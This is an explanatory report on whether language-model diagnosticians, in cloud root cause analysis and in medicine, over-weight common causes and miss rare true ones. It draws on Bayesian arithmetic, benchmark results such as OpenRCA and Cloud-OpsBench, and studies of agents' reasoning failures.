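# Do language models that diagnose failures miss rare but true causes?

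## When missing a rare cause is an error

A language model diagnostician is a language model, with or without software tools, that names the cause of a failure or an illness from its symptoms. Engineers use such systems to find out why an online service has failed, doctors use them to get suggestions about a patient, and AI researchers use them to look for faults in other AI models. A few causes usually account for most cases, and many others are rare. A model trained on a lot of text about the common causes could plausibly favor them too much and miss a rare cause that is true. Experiments can test whether models do this, but they first need a standard for which misses count as errors, because even a diagnostician that reasons perfectly will miss rare causes when the evidence for them is weak.

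### From symptoms to a named cause

In software, root cause analysis means finding the original fault behind a system failure, as opposed to its later symptoms. A large online service consists of many small programs that depend on one another, and *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) explains that a fault in one of them can produce symptoms across many others. The diagnosis is based on telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and request traces that a running system records. *LLM4Log* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the model usually gets logs from several components over a period of time, and sometimes a map of their dependencies, a record of recent changes and the alerts that went off. The model returns a description of the cause or the location of the faulty component, and in some systems it also gives advice on the repair.

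*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, by Palcuie, describes a recurring outage at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results for each conversation so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. When the cache fails, they have to reprocess many prompts at once, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling as the errors begin. Each time Palcuie asked Claude to explain such a graph, Claude's answer was that demand had risen and the company should add servers. The true cause was the lost cache. The diagnosis was wrong, but the cause it missed was not rare, since Palcuie says that incidents of this class happen quite often.

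Doctors usually learn the facts of a case gradually. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published hospital cases into exercises in which a model must ask for information. One opens with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, which antimicrobial drugs had not relieved. The model can then ask about her history, order tests, or give its one diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and releases a finding only on request. Along the way, the diagnostician needs a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings so far.

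### Bayes' rule and a worked example

How high on such a list a rare cause belongs depends on two things. One is its base rate, or prior: how probable the cause is before anyone considers the evidence of the case at hand. (For a disease the base rate often comes from its prevalence, the share of a population that has it.) The other is the likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the evidence is under one cause than under another. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the cause once the evidence has been taken into account. For two competing causes the rule is simplest in odds:

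posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a rare fault causes 1% of a company's incidents and a common fault causes the other 99%. A certain error message appears in 80% of the incidents with the rare fault and 4% of those with the common one, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Out of 1,000 incidents, the message appears in 8 of the 10 caused by the rare fault and in about 40 of the 990 caused by the common one. Seeing the message therefore raises the probability of the rare fault from a prior of 1% to a posterior of about 17% (8 out of about 48). The common fault is still more probable, so it is the correct answer.

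A diagnostician that follows the rule here names the common fault every time, so it gets all ten rare incidents wrong and 990 out of 1,000 right. One that names the rare fault whenever the message appears would catch eight of the ten but mislabel about 40 common incidents, and would get about 958 right. A count of missed rare causes is therefore a poor measure of reasoning quality unless one also knows how strong the evidence was. The same arithmetic applies to cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, a woman who tests positive has only about a 7% chance of having cancer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that this figure often surprises physicians.

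If the message is more specific, with a likelihood ratio of 300, the posterior odds become 300 to 99 and the probability of the rare fault rises to about 75%. Naming the common fault is now a mistake. The two faults are equally likely at a likelihood ratio of 99, where the evidence cancels the prior odds, and a rarer cause requires a higher ratio. *The First Positive* (2022) gives an example with a prevalence of 1 in 250,000. Even if a test detects every case and gives a false alarm for only 1 in 13,000 healthy people, a positive result has a 4.9% chance of being true.

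### The weight on the prior

A diagnostician can depart from the rule in either direction, and a single number captures the departure:

log posterior odds = *a* × log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

With *a* equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule. A value above 1 gives the base rate more weight as a prior than the rule allows, so a rare cause can be missed even when the evidence for it is strong. Base-rate neglect is the opposite error, where *a* is below 1 and rare causes are diagnosed too often. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026), a theoretical paper on human judgment, arrives at the same form for a choice between two outcomes, with a free weight on the prior.

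When *a* = 2, the diagnostician squares the prior odds. At a likelihood ratio of 300, it gives the rare fault a probability of 3% instead of the correct 75%, and so misses it. When *a* = 0, it ignores the prior, and at a ratio of only 20 it gives the rare fault 95% instead of the correct 17%. Language models do make this second kind of mistake. *DIAG* (2026) records a model in training that had to say which of two machines had produced a defective part. Machine A made 60% of the parts and had a defect rate of 5%, while machine B made 40% and had a rate of 3%. The model compared only the defect rates, so it gave the probability for machine A as 5/8 instead of 5/7. The error is small here, but if machine A had made just 1% of the parts, the same shortcut would still give 62.5%, when the correct answer would be under 2%.

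Over-weighting the prior changes only some diagnoses. In the example, squaring the prior odds changes the first-ranked answer only for likelihood ratios between 99 and about 9,800. Below that range, the common fault should rank first anyway, and above it, the evidence is strong enough that even a biased diagnostician ranks the rare cause first. A test set containing only very weak and very strong cases could therefore miss the bias. Within the range, even mild over-weighting can change the answer. At a ratio of 300, any exponent *a* above 1.24 is enough to rank the common fault above the rare cause.

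It is hard to infer *a* from behaviour. Shavit points out that when someone revises too little, the pattern alone does not settle whether they give the prior too much weight or the evidence too little. Halving the weight of the evidence ranks the causes in the same order as doubling the weight of the prior, so only the stated probabilities distinguish the two errors. At a likelihood ratio of 300, a diagnostician that treats the prior correctly but halves the log likelihood ratio gives the rare fault 15%, while one that doubles the prior's weight gives it 3%, and both name the common fault. A false belief about frequencies is just as hard to distinguish. A diagnostician that applies Bayes' rule correctly, but believes that the rare fault causes one incident in 10,000 rather than one in 100, also arrives at 3%.

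### Four reasons for a miss

Even when a model is clearly wrong to miss a rare cause, its prior may not be the reason. The model may never have considered the cause, either because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it failed to recall the cause in this case. It may have considered the cause but given it too low a prior. It may have failed to gather the evidence that would have settled the matter, or it may have had that evidence and misread it. Only giving the cause too low a prior is strictly a bias toward common explanations. These errors also need different remedies. For example, a better list of hypotheses won't help a model that misreads its logs.

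Gathering evidence matters most when the diagnostician has to request it. In the exercises of Nori and colleagues, a model must order the exact confirmatory test to see a finding that occurs in only one disease and so has an enormous likelihood ratio. In cloud systems, *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents (models that call tools in a loop) that keep inspecting peripheral resources when a program's start-up record may already show the fault, such as a missing credential. Examining the data closely can also reveal an unusual cause. Palcuie relates that on a New Year's Eve, Claude traced a run of server errors to about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images, found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same batch, and concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have filed an ordinary software bug.

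Models can misread evidence in several ways. In some *Cloud-OpsBench* cases, an agent tests a connection on the wrong port, gets a real failure, and treats its own mistake as a symptom of the outage. Other evidence looks alarming but is nearly worthless for diagnosis. On one banking system in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, routine memory clean-up causes a memory metric to be flagged in 97% of fault-free periods. Even if the metric were flagged in every faulty period, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.03. The same paper finds that the model's final answer often departs from its own analysis. This doesn't fit neatly under any of the four reasons, because the model may have read the evidence correctly up to the last step.

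In practice the reasons overlap. A model that assigns a disease a very low probability will not order the test for it, and anchoring, which means settling early on one hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives, can start from a prior and lead to missing evidence. Claude's misdiagnosis of the failed cache at Anthropic also has more than one possible explanation. Palcuie says Claude confused correlation with causation, but it may also have started from the wrong base rate, because it lacked the engineers' knowledge that caches often fail in their system. A note in Claude's instructions fixed this case, though Palcuie thinks it would not help with others.

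Top-k accuracy, which medical papers often call Recall@k, is the share of cases in which the true cause is among the first *k* answers. It can help show whether a model ranked the true cause too low or left it out. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on the written findings of 322 radiology quiz cases, asking for one main diagnosis and two alternatives. The main diagnosis was right in 57.8% of cases, and one of the three was right in 64.9%. The model therefore listed the right disease but ranked it too low in 23 cases, and did not list it at all in 113. Because the list had only three places, a disease's absence does not prove that the model never considered it. In one case the true diagnosis was pelvic actinomycosis, an uncommon bacterial infection, but the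 model answered pelvic inflammatory disease and did not list actinomycosis. When a reworded prompt said that rare diseases were more likely than usual, the model ranked actinomycosis first, so it already had the knowledge and findings it needed to name the disease. The new prompt may have raised the model's prior for rare diseases or merely reminded it of them.

### Rare causes and novel ones

Even a thin record of a rare cause gives a rough base rate and some idea of its symptoms. A novel cause has no recorded cases, so the usual estimate of its rate, occurrences divided by opportunities, is zero. Under Bayes' rule, a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. *The First Positive* takes up the same problem for a false alarm that nobody has yet observed. A standard remedy, which goes back to Laplace, is to add one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the count.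 After 1,000 incidents without a novel cause, the estimated chance that the next one has a novel cause is then about 0.1%.

That corrects the prior but not the likelihood ratio. Suppose the known causes would produce the evidence at hand only once in 100,000 incidents. If an unknown cause would produce it once in 100, the two explanations are about equally likely. If it would do so once in 10,000, the unknown cause has a probability of 1%. Nobody can say which figure is right for a cause nobody has described. A diagnostician can at most reserve some probability for "none of the known causes" and notice when every known cause fits badly. Good performance on rare but documented diseases is therefore weak evidence about novel failures.

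### Ranking by probability and ranking by cost

Engineers should sometimes act first on a less probable cause because missing it would cost more. Suppose the rare fault in the example silently corrupts customers' data, at a cost of $100,000 for each day it goes untreated, and the common fault is an overloaded server that costs $5,000 a day. The engineers can pursue only one of them today. Given the message with a likelihood ratio of 20, the data fault has a probability of 17%. If they treat the server first, their expected loss is 17% of $100,000, or about $17,000. If they treat the data fault first, it is 83% of $5,000, or about $4,200. They should therefore start with the data fault, and this holds as long as its probability is above 4.8%. *Cognitive Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (Newman and Kohn, 2018) describes a similar rule in medicine, in which the doctor works out the probability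 of disease after the test and compares it with a treatment threshold that balances risks and benefits.

Scoring only the first answer can hide this error. At a ratio of 20, the diagnostician that squares the prior odds gets full marks because it names the common fault, as Bayes' rule does. But it gives the data fault a probability of 0.2% instead of 17%, so low that nobody would investigate it. Conversely, a model that lists a dangerous rare disease first may be sensibly weighing the harm of missing it, not neglecting base rates. For a test to be fair, its instructions must specify whether the model should name the most probable cause or the one to rule out first.

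### A test for over-weighting

A lower score on rare causes than on common ones does not establish over-weighting, because rare cases may also be harder, less typical or less well documented. The test that would show it keeps the evidence equal, varies the base rate, and compares the diagnostician's ranking with the one that Bayes' rule gives. The evidence must be complete from the start, so that poor questioning cannot explain the result, and the true cause must be on the list. With a likelihood ratio of 300, the rare cause should get these probabilities:

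| Base rate of the rare cause | Prior ignored (*a* = 0) | Bayes' rule (*a* = 1) | Prior odds squared (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 23% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 75% | 3% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97% | 79% |

Under Bayes' rule, the first-ranked answer changes from the common cause to the rare one when the rare cause's base rate is about 0.33%, but with squared prior odds it changes only at about 5.5%. The base rate at which the answer changes therefore gives an estimate of *a*, provided the model weighs the evidence correctly. Repeating the test with several likelihood ratios and asking the model for probabilities checks whether it does, as long as those probabilities reflect its actual confidence.

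Real cases seldom come with known likelihood ratios, but two methods can partly substitute for them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* infers base-rate neglect from how decisions differ between a disease with a low base rate and one with a high base rate, so participants don't have to calculate anything. Rottman (2016), in *Physician Bayesian updating from personal beliefs about the base rate*, compared physicians' judgments after a test result with the answer that Bayes' rule gives from their own beliefs about the disease and the test. This separates holding a wrong belief about how common a disease is from using that belief incorrectly. The distinction matters for language models because their estimates of how common things are come largely from text. Stating the base rate in the prompt controls for the belief, but a model may not use a stated number the same way it uses a prior learned in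 training.

An experiment outside diagnosis shows that the weight a model gives a base rate can be measured, and that it can be below or above 1. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open-weight models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them that the share of AI texts was either 20% or 80%. An ideal observer's log odds would shift by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two. Before post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant, the models shifted by 6–51% of that amount, which is base-rate neglect. Afterwards, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount, and the sixth stayed below half. The finding is suggestive at most for diagnosis. The post-trained models also gave more extreme answers in response to the texts themselves, so not every model gave the base rate more weight relative to the evidence. For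 one of them, naming the human share first instead of the AI share cut the shift roughly in half.

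## What cloud-failure benchmarks can show about rare faults

To test whether a diagnostician over-weights common causes, researchers need many cases whose true cause is known, and they need to know how often each cause occurs. In cloud software the known causes are easy to get, because engineers can break a test system on purpose and record what they broke. The frequencies are a bigger problem, because in most benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) the designers decide how often each fault occurs, which limits what the scores can show about rare faults.

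### How researchers build a test case

To create a typical case, researchers run a copy of an online service under artificial traffic and inject one fault, such as a wrong network port or an overloaded processor. They record the telemetry while the service malfunctions and keep the injected fault as the correct answer. The model gets a short complaint and either the telemetry or tools for querying it. It must identify one or more of the faulty component, the type of fault, and the time the fault began. A program then compares its answer with the injected fault.

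In *Cloud-OpsBench*, a language model plans each fault, a second agent restores the test system to health and carries out the plan, and a third checks that the fault took hold. The check is needed because such systems partly repair themselves. If the plan blocks one machine, for example, the software may start the program on another. The researchers then save the system's replies to all supported queries, so that every model investigates the same incident. These replies average 599 per case for a small online shop and 1,708 for a larger train-booking service. The researchers dropped 46 of the 800 planned faults because they produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms, leaving 754 cases of 57 fault types. Other benchmarks use live systems, where the same fault can turn out differently each time. According to *Cloud-OpsBench*, ORCA-bench (Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents query a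 fixed six-day record of telemetry.

Several later papers build on *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with over 68 GB of telemetry. In one query, the model must find the component and the reason behind a failure in the market between 9:00 and 9:30 on 20 March 2022. The correct answer is a shipping service with a heavy disk-read load. A model gets the point only if every requested element is right, with a tolerance of one minute for the starting time.

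Both benchmarks give the model a list of all permitted components and fault types. The list makes scoring simple, but it also removes one way to miss a rare cause, because a model can pick a fault from the list that it would never have proposed on its own. Since the right answer is always on the list, neither benchmark tests novel causes.

### How scores have changed

When OpenRCA was published, Claude 3.5 had the best result on it, solving 38 of the 335 failures (11.34%) with an agent that writes and runs code to search the telemetry. Without the agent, the same model solved 5.37% when given only the metrics that engineers had picked as useful, and 3.88% when given a balanced random sample of metrics.

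The same agent scores roughly twice as high with a newer model. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) reran the agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it solved 74 of the 335 failures, or 22%. They also cite RCAFlow, a system that gives the model a written troubleshooting workflow. With the model DeepSeek-V3, RCAFlow solved between 34% and 47% of the failures, depending on the service. Without the workflow, it solved only 10% to 16%, so much of its success depended on knowledge people had written down. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

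A model can get a full score on some OpenRCA cases without naming the fault. On one of the market's two installations, 30 of the 78 cases don't require the type of fault, and only 6 require all three elements. The number of possible answers also differs between services. By Gopal and Krishnan's count, a blind guess at component and reason has a 1 in 840 chance of being right for the market and a 1 in 112 chance for the bank.

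Agents score much higher on some other benchmarks. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), three general-purpose agents, including Claude Code, reached a top-1 accuracy of 77.6% to 79.6%. They outperformed every agent in the comparison that was built for root cause analysis, including OpenRCA's own agent, which reached 46.6%. That agent scored far lower on OpenRCA itself, so scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

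In the main experiment of *Cloud-OpsBench*, eleven models used the same simple agent. On average, they correctly identified both the component and the fault type in 59% of cases on the shop and 49% on the train service. The best scores were 78% for GLM-5.1 on the shop and 68% for GPT-5 on the train service. When GLM-5.1 ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could make more tool calls, it scored 86% on the shop and 67% on the train service.

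### Correct answers without the confirming evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* also checks whether the agent saw the facts that would confirm its diagnosis. In one kind of case, a service can't find the programs behind it because it looks for the wrong label. To confirm this, the agent must see both that label and the one the programs have.

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without having seen all the evidence the researchers had listed to confirm it in 33.1% of all cases on the shop and 29.4% on the train service. It was right in 68% of cases on each, so more than two fifths of its correct answers were not fully confirmed. The researchers then read 100 such investigations by GPT-5 and two other models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, the evidence still fitted several faults and the agent had guessed. In the other 5, it had found valid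 evidence that the researchers had not listed.

OpenRCA 2.0, a 2026 successor to OpenRCA, records the causal path from each fault to its symptoms alongside the correct answers. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data systems, cites a similar result from OpenRCA 2.0, that many correct identifications had no grounding in the evidence.

An agent that guesses the usual cause of an error message will be right when that is the true cause, but wrong when an unusual fault produced the same message. An agent can therefore score highly while habitually relying on the prior. But failing to confirm a diagnosis does not establish that habit, since a specific error message can be strong evidence by itself.

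The list of permitted answers may also have helped. In one shop case, the product catalogue's slowest responses went from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The code contained a three-second pause, and the agent correctly reported an artificial delay without ever opening the code. In a real shop, a deliberate pause would be an odd thing to suspect before looking at the code, but here "artificial delay" was one of the options.

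### Frequencies that the designers chose

*Cloud-OpsBench* takes its fault types from developer forums, academic papers and the documentation of Kubernetes (software that many companies use to run their services). The categories differ in size, with 164 cases of scheduling faults and only 40 of failures in the cluster's own components, mostly because some categories contain more fault types. Each category averages about 10 to 19 cases per type, so faults that are rare in practice get about as many cases as common ones. No category consists of faults that are rare within the benchmark, and readers can't tell from the counts which faults are rare outside it.

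The benchmark sorts its fault categories by difficulty, and accuracy drops sharply on the hardest. On the train service, GPT-5 was right in 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard cases there are performance faults such as network delay and processor overload, which are familiar to anyone who runs servers, so "hard" does not mean "rare". These faults are hard to diagnose because all the programs can look healthy and the injected fault leaves no explicit trace. Easy faults, such as a program that cannot download its own image, often produce a message that nearly identifies the cause.

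In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger set of faults, making 9,152 injections into the train-booking service. They kept the 1,430 cases in which users would have noticed slow or failing requests. A large share of the other faults were silent. Of the 31 fault types they designed, 25 consistently affected users. How often each type appears in the benchmark therefore depends on how the researchers sampled faults and how visibly each type affects users. They acknowledge that the mix may not match real incidents.

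Eleven diagnostic methods ranked the right cause first in 21% of these cases on average, and the best method did so in 37%. Fang and colleagues describe the methods as data-driven, not as language models, so the scores show that the cases are difficult, but we can't infer anything about a language model's priors from them.

Their study of older benchmarks is more useful here. They wrote a simple rule that blames whichever component has the most alerts, and it often matched or beat the specialised methods. On one set of 30 train-booking failures, the rule was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised method. In most of the older cases, the faulty component also showed the most prominent symptoms, which is strong enough evidence to hide a moderate bias toward common faults. Some of the older benchmarks also contain only one or two categories of fault, and others are so skewed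 that a model could do well by always naming the most common one.

The fault frequencies in OpenRCA are not natural either. Xu and colleagues started with 1,753 failure records, but some services had up to 100 times as many as others. They thinned the larger sets, leaving 412 records, then removed another 77 because the telemetry was missing, did not reveal a cause, or pointed to a different cause from the one on record. This filtering makes the benchmark a fairer test of skill, but it may remove unusual faults more often than familiar ones. Xu and colleagues describe the records as real-world failures, while Gopal and Krishnan treat those on the market system as injected. On one installation, Gopal and Krishnan found a median gap of 26.6 minutes between faults, so the effects of one could run into the period under investigation for another.

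A benchmark with an even mix of faults can penalise good judgment. Suppose that in real companies processor overload is 20 times as common as a certain coding error, and that the evidence in a case is 10 times as probable under the coding error. Overload is then the better answer in a real company, by 2 to 1, but the coding error is the better answer in a benchmark with equal numbers of both faults, by 10 to 1. A model that uses real-world base rates would get the benchmark case wrong and look biased toward common causes, though it would only be at fault if someone had told it about the mix.

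### Real incident reports

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses real incidents instead of injected faults. It collects 950 reports that engineers at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian published after those incidents, so no researcher decided how many configuration errors or hardware failures there should be. The reports are still not a fair sample of outages, because they cover only incidents that a company chose to explain in public, and 429 of them come from Atlassian alone.

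The researchers removed sentences that gave away the cause, and GPT-4.1 condensed what was left. Eight models then received the title and the summary, without telemetry or a list of permitted answers, and described the cause. Automatic measures compared each description with the engineers' explanation. Some counted shared words, and one, BERTScore, estimated similarity of meaning.

In one report, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours on 18 July 2022. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that distributes incoming traffic across servers. The model's answer was that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The cause was wrong, but the answer still received high scores. Tran and colleagues explain that engineers often write "A due to B", where A is what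 customers noticed and B is the cause. The summary usually mentions A, so an answer can repeat A, get B wrong and still share many words with the correct explanation.

The researchers checked 375 answers from three of the better models by hand and judged 99 of them correct (26.4%). Only 7 of those were precise, and nearly all the others were right but lacked details. Yet the top answers from all eight models had an average BERTScore between 77 and 82 out of 100 on all five companies' systems. Because good and poor answers get such similar scores, naming a specific, unusual cause does little to raise a model's score. A model can even score higher by restating the symptoms and adding something vague.

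The load-balancer case is only weak evidence that the model leans toward common causes. Nothing in the summary pointed to a load balancer, so even a perfect reasoner could not have singled it out. The model's answer was also too broad to count as a guess at one common cause. The true cause may not have been rare, either. Another report in the collection traces an April 2022 Gmail delay to a configuration change and says that Google's engineers often make such changes. A model that simply guessed a common cause might have done better by answering "a configuration change". Tran and colleagues list configuration errors among their categories but do not report accuracy by category.

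The models also rarely declined to name a cause for lack of evidence, doing so in only 16 of the 276 wrong answers. The other 260 named a cause, even though a short summary of the symptoms often fits many.

### Comparing predicted with true frequencies

A model that favors common causes names common faults more often than they occur and rare faults less often, which would show up in its wrong answers. The table gives invented results for two models that each diagnose the same 100 incidents and get 70 right.

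| Cause | True cases | Correct (either model) | Times model A named it | Times model B named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded processor | 50 | 40 | 59 | 50 |
| Memory leak | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong network port | 15 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| Expired certificate | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Both models were right on 80% of the processor cases and 40% of the certificate cases, so accuracy by cause makes both look biased against rare faults. Only model A favoured the common cause. It named the processor 59 times, when the true count was 50, and the two rarer causes 11 times, when the true count was 20. Model B made as many mistakes, but they did not favour any one cause. It missed three expired certificates and reported three that did not exist, so it had trouble recognising the fault but did not under-report it.

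Model A's pattern would still not prove that it over-weights the prior. In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents, where the error message had a likelihood ratio of 20, the rare fault occurred ten times, and even a perfect reasoner never named it.

Using probabilities avoids this problem. If a diagnostician follows Bayes' rule and has the right base rates and likelihoods, the probabilities it gives a cause over many incidents should add up to roughly the number of incidents with that cause. In the example, about 48 incidents with the message have a probability of about 17% each and contribute 8 to the total. The other 952 have a probability of about 0.2% each and contribute 2, which gives the correct total of 10. For a diagnostician that squares the prior odds, the total is only about 0.1. To run this check, a benchmark would have to give the model each fault's frequency in the test and require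 a probability for every candidate. *Cloud-OpsBench* requires only the final diagnosis.

### The closest available figures

Neither *Cloud-OpsBench* nor *CloudIR-Bench* reports both how often each fault occurred and how often the models named it. *Cloud-OpsBench* does describe cases where agents mistook endless loops, artificial delays and excessive file operations in the code for overload or a performance fault, which is a more familiar kind of explanation. But the researchers found these examples by reading a selection of failures, and they do not say how often agents made the opposite mistake.

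Gopal and Krishnan come closest, with counts of correct answers by fault type. On one installation of the market system, GPT-5.2 had 64 faults to name. They tested it with no additional guidance, with rules that people had written with the help of an AI coding assistant, and with rules that a model had extracted from analyses of 70 past cases on the other installation. The rules describe which patterns in the metrics distinguish one fault from another. These are the results for the six most frequent container faults and for all 15 types together:

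| Fault type | Cases | Correct without rules | Correct with curated rules | Correct with extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet retransmission | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory load | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Processor load | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Packet corruption | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Disk-read load | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Packet loss | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All 15 types | 64 | 15 | 29 | 33 |

Without rules, the model got 15 of the 64 cases right, and 10 of those 15 came from the 13 cases of processor or memory load in containers. The model may have fallen back on the best-known resource problems, or processor and memory metrics may be easier to read. It correctly answered "processor load" six times, but the published counts cover only correct answers, so they don't show how often it gave that answer in total. A total of 6 would mean it recognised the fault well, while a total of 30 would mean it was right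 mostly because it repeated the answer.

The model identified none of the six disk-read faults without rules and all six with either set of rules, from the same telemetry. The telemetry therefore contained enough evidence, and the model either lacked the knowledge to interpret it or gave it too little weight. Under one extracted rule, the model should blame disk reads when they jump suddenly, even if the processor also looks abnormal. This rule corrects how the model interprets the evidence and includes nothing about how common either fault is.

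Gopal and Krishnan found that the answers of RCLAgent, another agent running on GPT-5.2, clustered on generic causes such as network latency. Container network latency was the true cause in only four of the experiment's 70 cases, so the agent favoured an answer that was generic but not common in the test. This could reflect a prior learned elsewhere, or a method that relies mainly on slow requests and so tends to find latency. Without counts of the wrong answers, it is hard to tell how strong the tendency was.

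The results with extracted rules also show that rarity can hurt diagnosis independently of priors. For the twelve fault types with at least four past cases, the extracted rules raised the number of correct answers from 14 to 32 out of 56. For the three types with only one or two past cases, the number stayed at 1 out of 8. In one of those three types, packet loss, three of the five cases were diagnosed correctly with the curated rules, so at least some were identifiable from the telemetry, but none were diagnosed correctly with the rules extracted from two past cases. These numbers are small, and nearly all come from single runs.

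## Why agents settle on the wrong cause of a cloud failure

GPT-5.2 missed all six disk-read faults on the market system, but the score does not show whether it overlooked them, rejected them or never thought of them. Researchers can find out by reading the model's written reasoning and tool calls, and several groups have done this for thousands of runs. They find that agents often commit to an early or conspicuous anomaly and fail to use evidence they already have. This differs from favoring common causes, although both errors can produce the same wrong answer.

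### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested models' reasoning without requiring them to search telemetry. They gave each model a list of alerts marking unusual log messages, metrics and request traces, and access to a map of the system. Each incident had one injected fault, and the model had to return three ranked explanations. The 152 incidents from GAIA, a public dataset, covered five types of fault. The other 148 came from OpenRCA's online market system and covered fifteen.

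The researchers tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in up to three workflows. In the simplest, the model received everything at once and answered in one pass. In the second, called ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools, for example to look up a component's neighbors. In the third, it wrote a plan and carried it out. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

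Accuracy was low. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, included the right component and fault type among its three explanations in at most 36% of incidents on GAIA and 9% on the market, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. Tools often made no difference or lowered the score. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, fell from 10% to 1% on GAIA when it had to plan first. Much stronger models exist now, so the kinds of error are more informative than the scores.

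From 170 sample outputs, Riddell and colleagues compiled a list of 16 reasoning failures, and GPT-5 then looked for them in 3,073 investigations. Four had the clearest link to wrong answers:

- anchoring on one cause
- stalling, where the model repeated the same plan or deliberation without making progress
- arbitrary choice of evidence, where it relied on some alerts and ignored others for no apparent reason
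- failure to update, where it kept a claim that later evidence contradicted, such as blaming a cache after a tool had shown the cache to be normal

### Why the link to accuracy is only an association

Riddell and colleagues measured the link between each failure and accuracy in two ways. The risk difference is the accuracy of runs with the failure minus the accuracy of runs without it. The relative risk is the first accuracy divided by the second. All four failures had a risk difference below −15 percentage points and a relative risk below 0.55, so a correct answer was more than 45% less likely when the failure was present.

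These figures don't establish that the failures caused the wrong answers. In the following invented example, anchoring has no effect at all:

| Incidents | Correct when the model anchored | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| 100 hard | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All 200 | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) |

The overall risk difference is −21 points and the relative risk is 0.52, as bad as the published results. But among incidents of the same difficulty, the model does equally well whether or not it anchors. The overall difference arises because the model anchors more often on hard incidents.

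Differences between models can have the same effect. Llama 3.2 was one of the two models most prone to anchoring and similar errors, and it was also the least accurate, perhaps for other reasons. The labelling is another problem, because GPT-5 was given the true cause of each incident when it labelled the failures. It was instructed not to mark a failure just because the answer was wrong, but neglected evidence is easier to notice when you know the true cause.

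Some of the 16 types of failure were even associated with higher accuracy, including blaming the component that reported a symptom instead of the one that caused it. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that models had to give three explanations. A model with one good explanation had to invent two more, and a poor third explanation could receive a failure label while the first counted as correct.

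### Errors that persist in stronger models

Researchers can test whether an error matters by trying to remove it and seeing whether accuracy improves. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues first measured how common different errors were. They ran OpenRCA's own agent on all 335 failures with five models, for a total of 1,675 runs, and sorted the errors into 12 types of pitfall. The table compares the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 12.5% of the cases fully right, with the least accurate, Claude Sonnet 4, which got 3.9%.

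| Pitfall | All five models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread what the data meant | 71.2% | 66.9% | 79.5% |
| Skipped a relevant metric or component | 63.9% | 68.4% | 73.5% |
| Took the first anomaly it met as the cause | 39.9% | 40.0% | 34.2% |
| Wrote code that failed | 27.2% | 1.8% | 65.5% |
| Ran code that did not match the instruction (share of steps) | 18.8% | 0.5% | 24.8% |

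The stronger model almost eliminated the coding and communication problems, but it still misread data, left gaps in its search and stopped at the first anomaly about as often as the others. Kim and colleagues conclude that these errors come from the agent framework, the software that organizes the model's work. Their experiment can't establish this, because all five models ran in the same framework and the errors could instead come from a weakness the models share.

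*Beyond Fault Localization* found that both the framework and the model affect accuracy. The general-purpose agents that beat the specialized ones ran on the same Qwen model, so their lead came from the framework. Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of the best frameworks raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%. As the chain between the fault and the visible symptom grew from two steps to five, Qwen's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 57.1%, while Claude's stayed between 85.7% and 96.8%.

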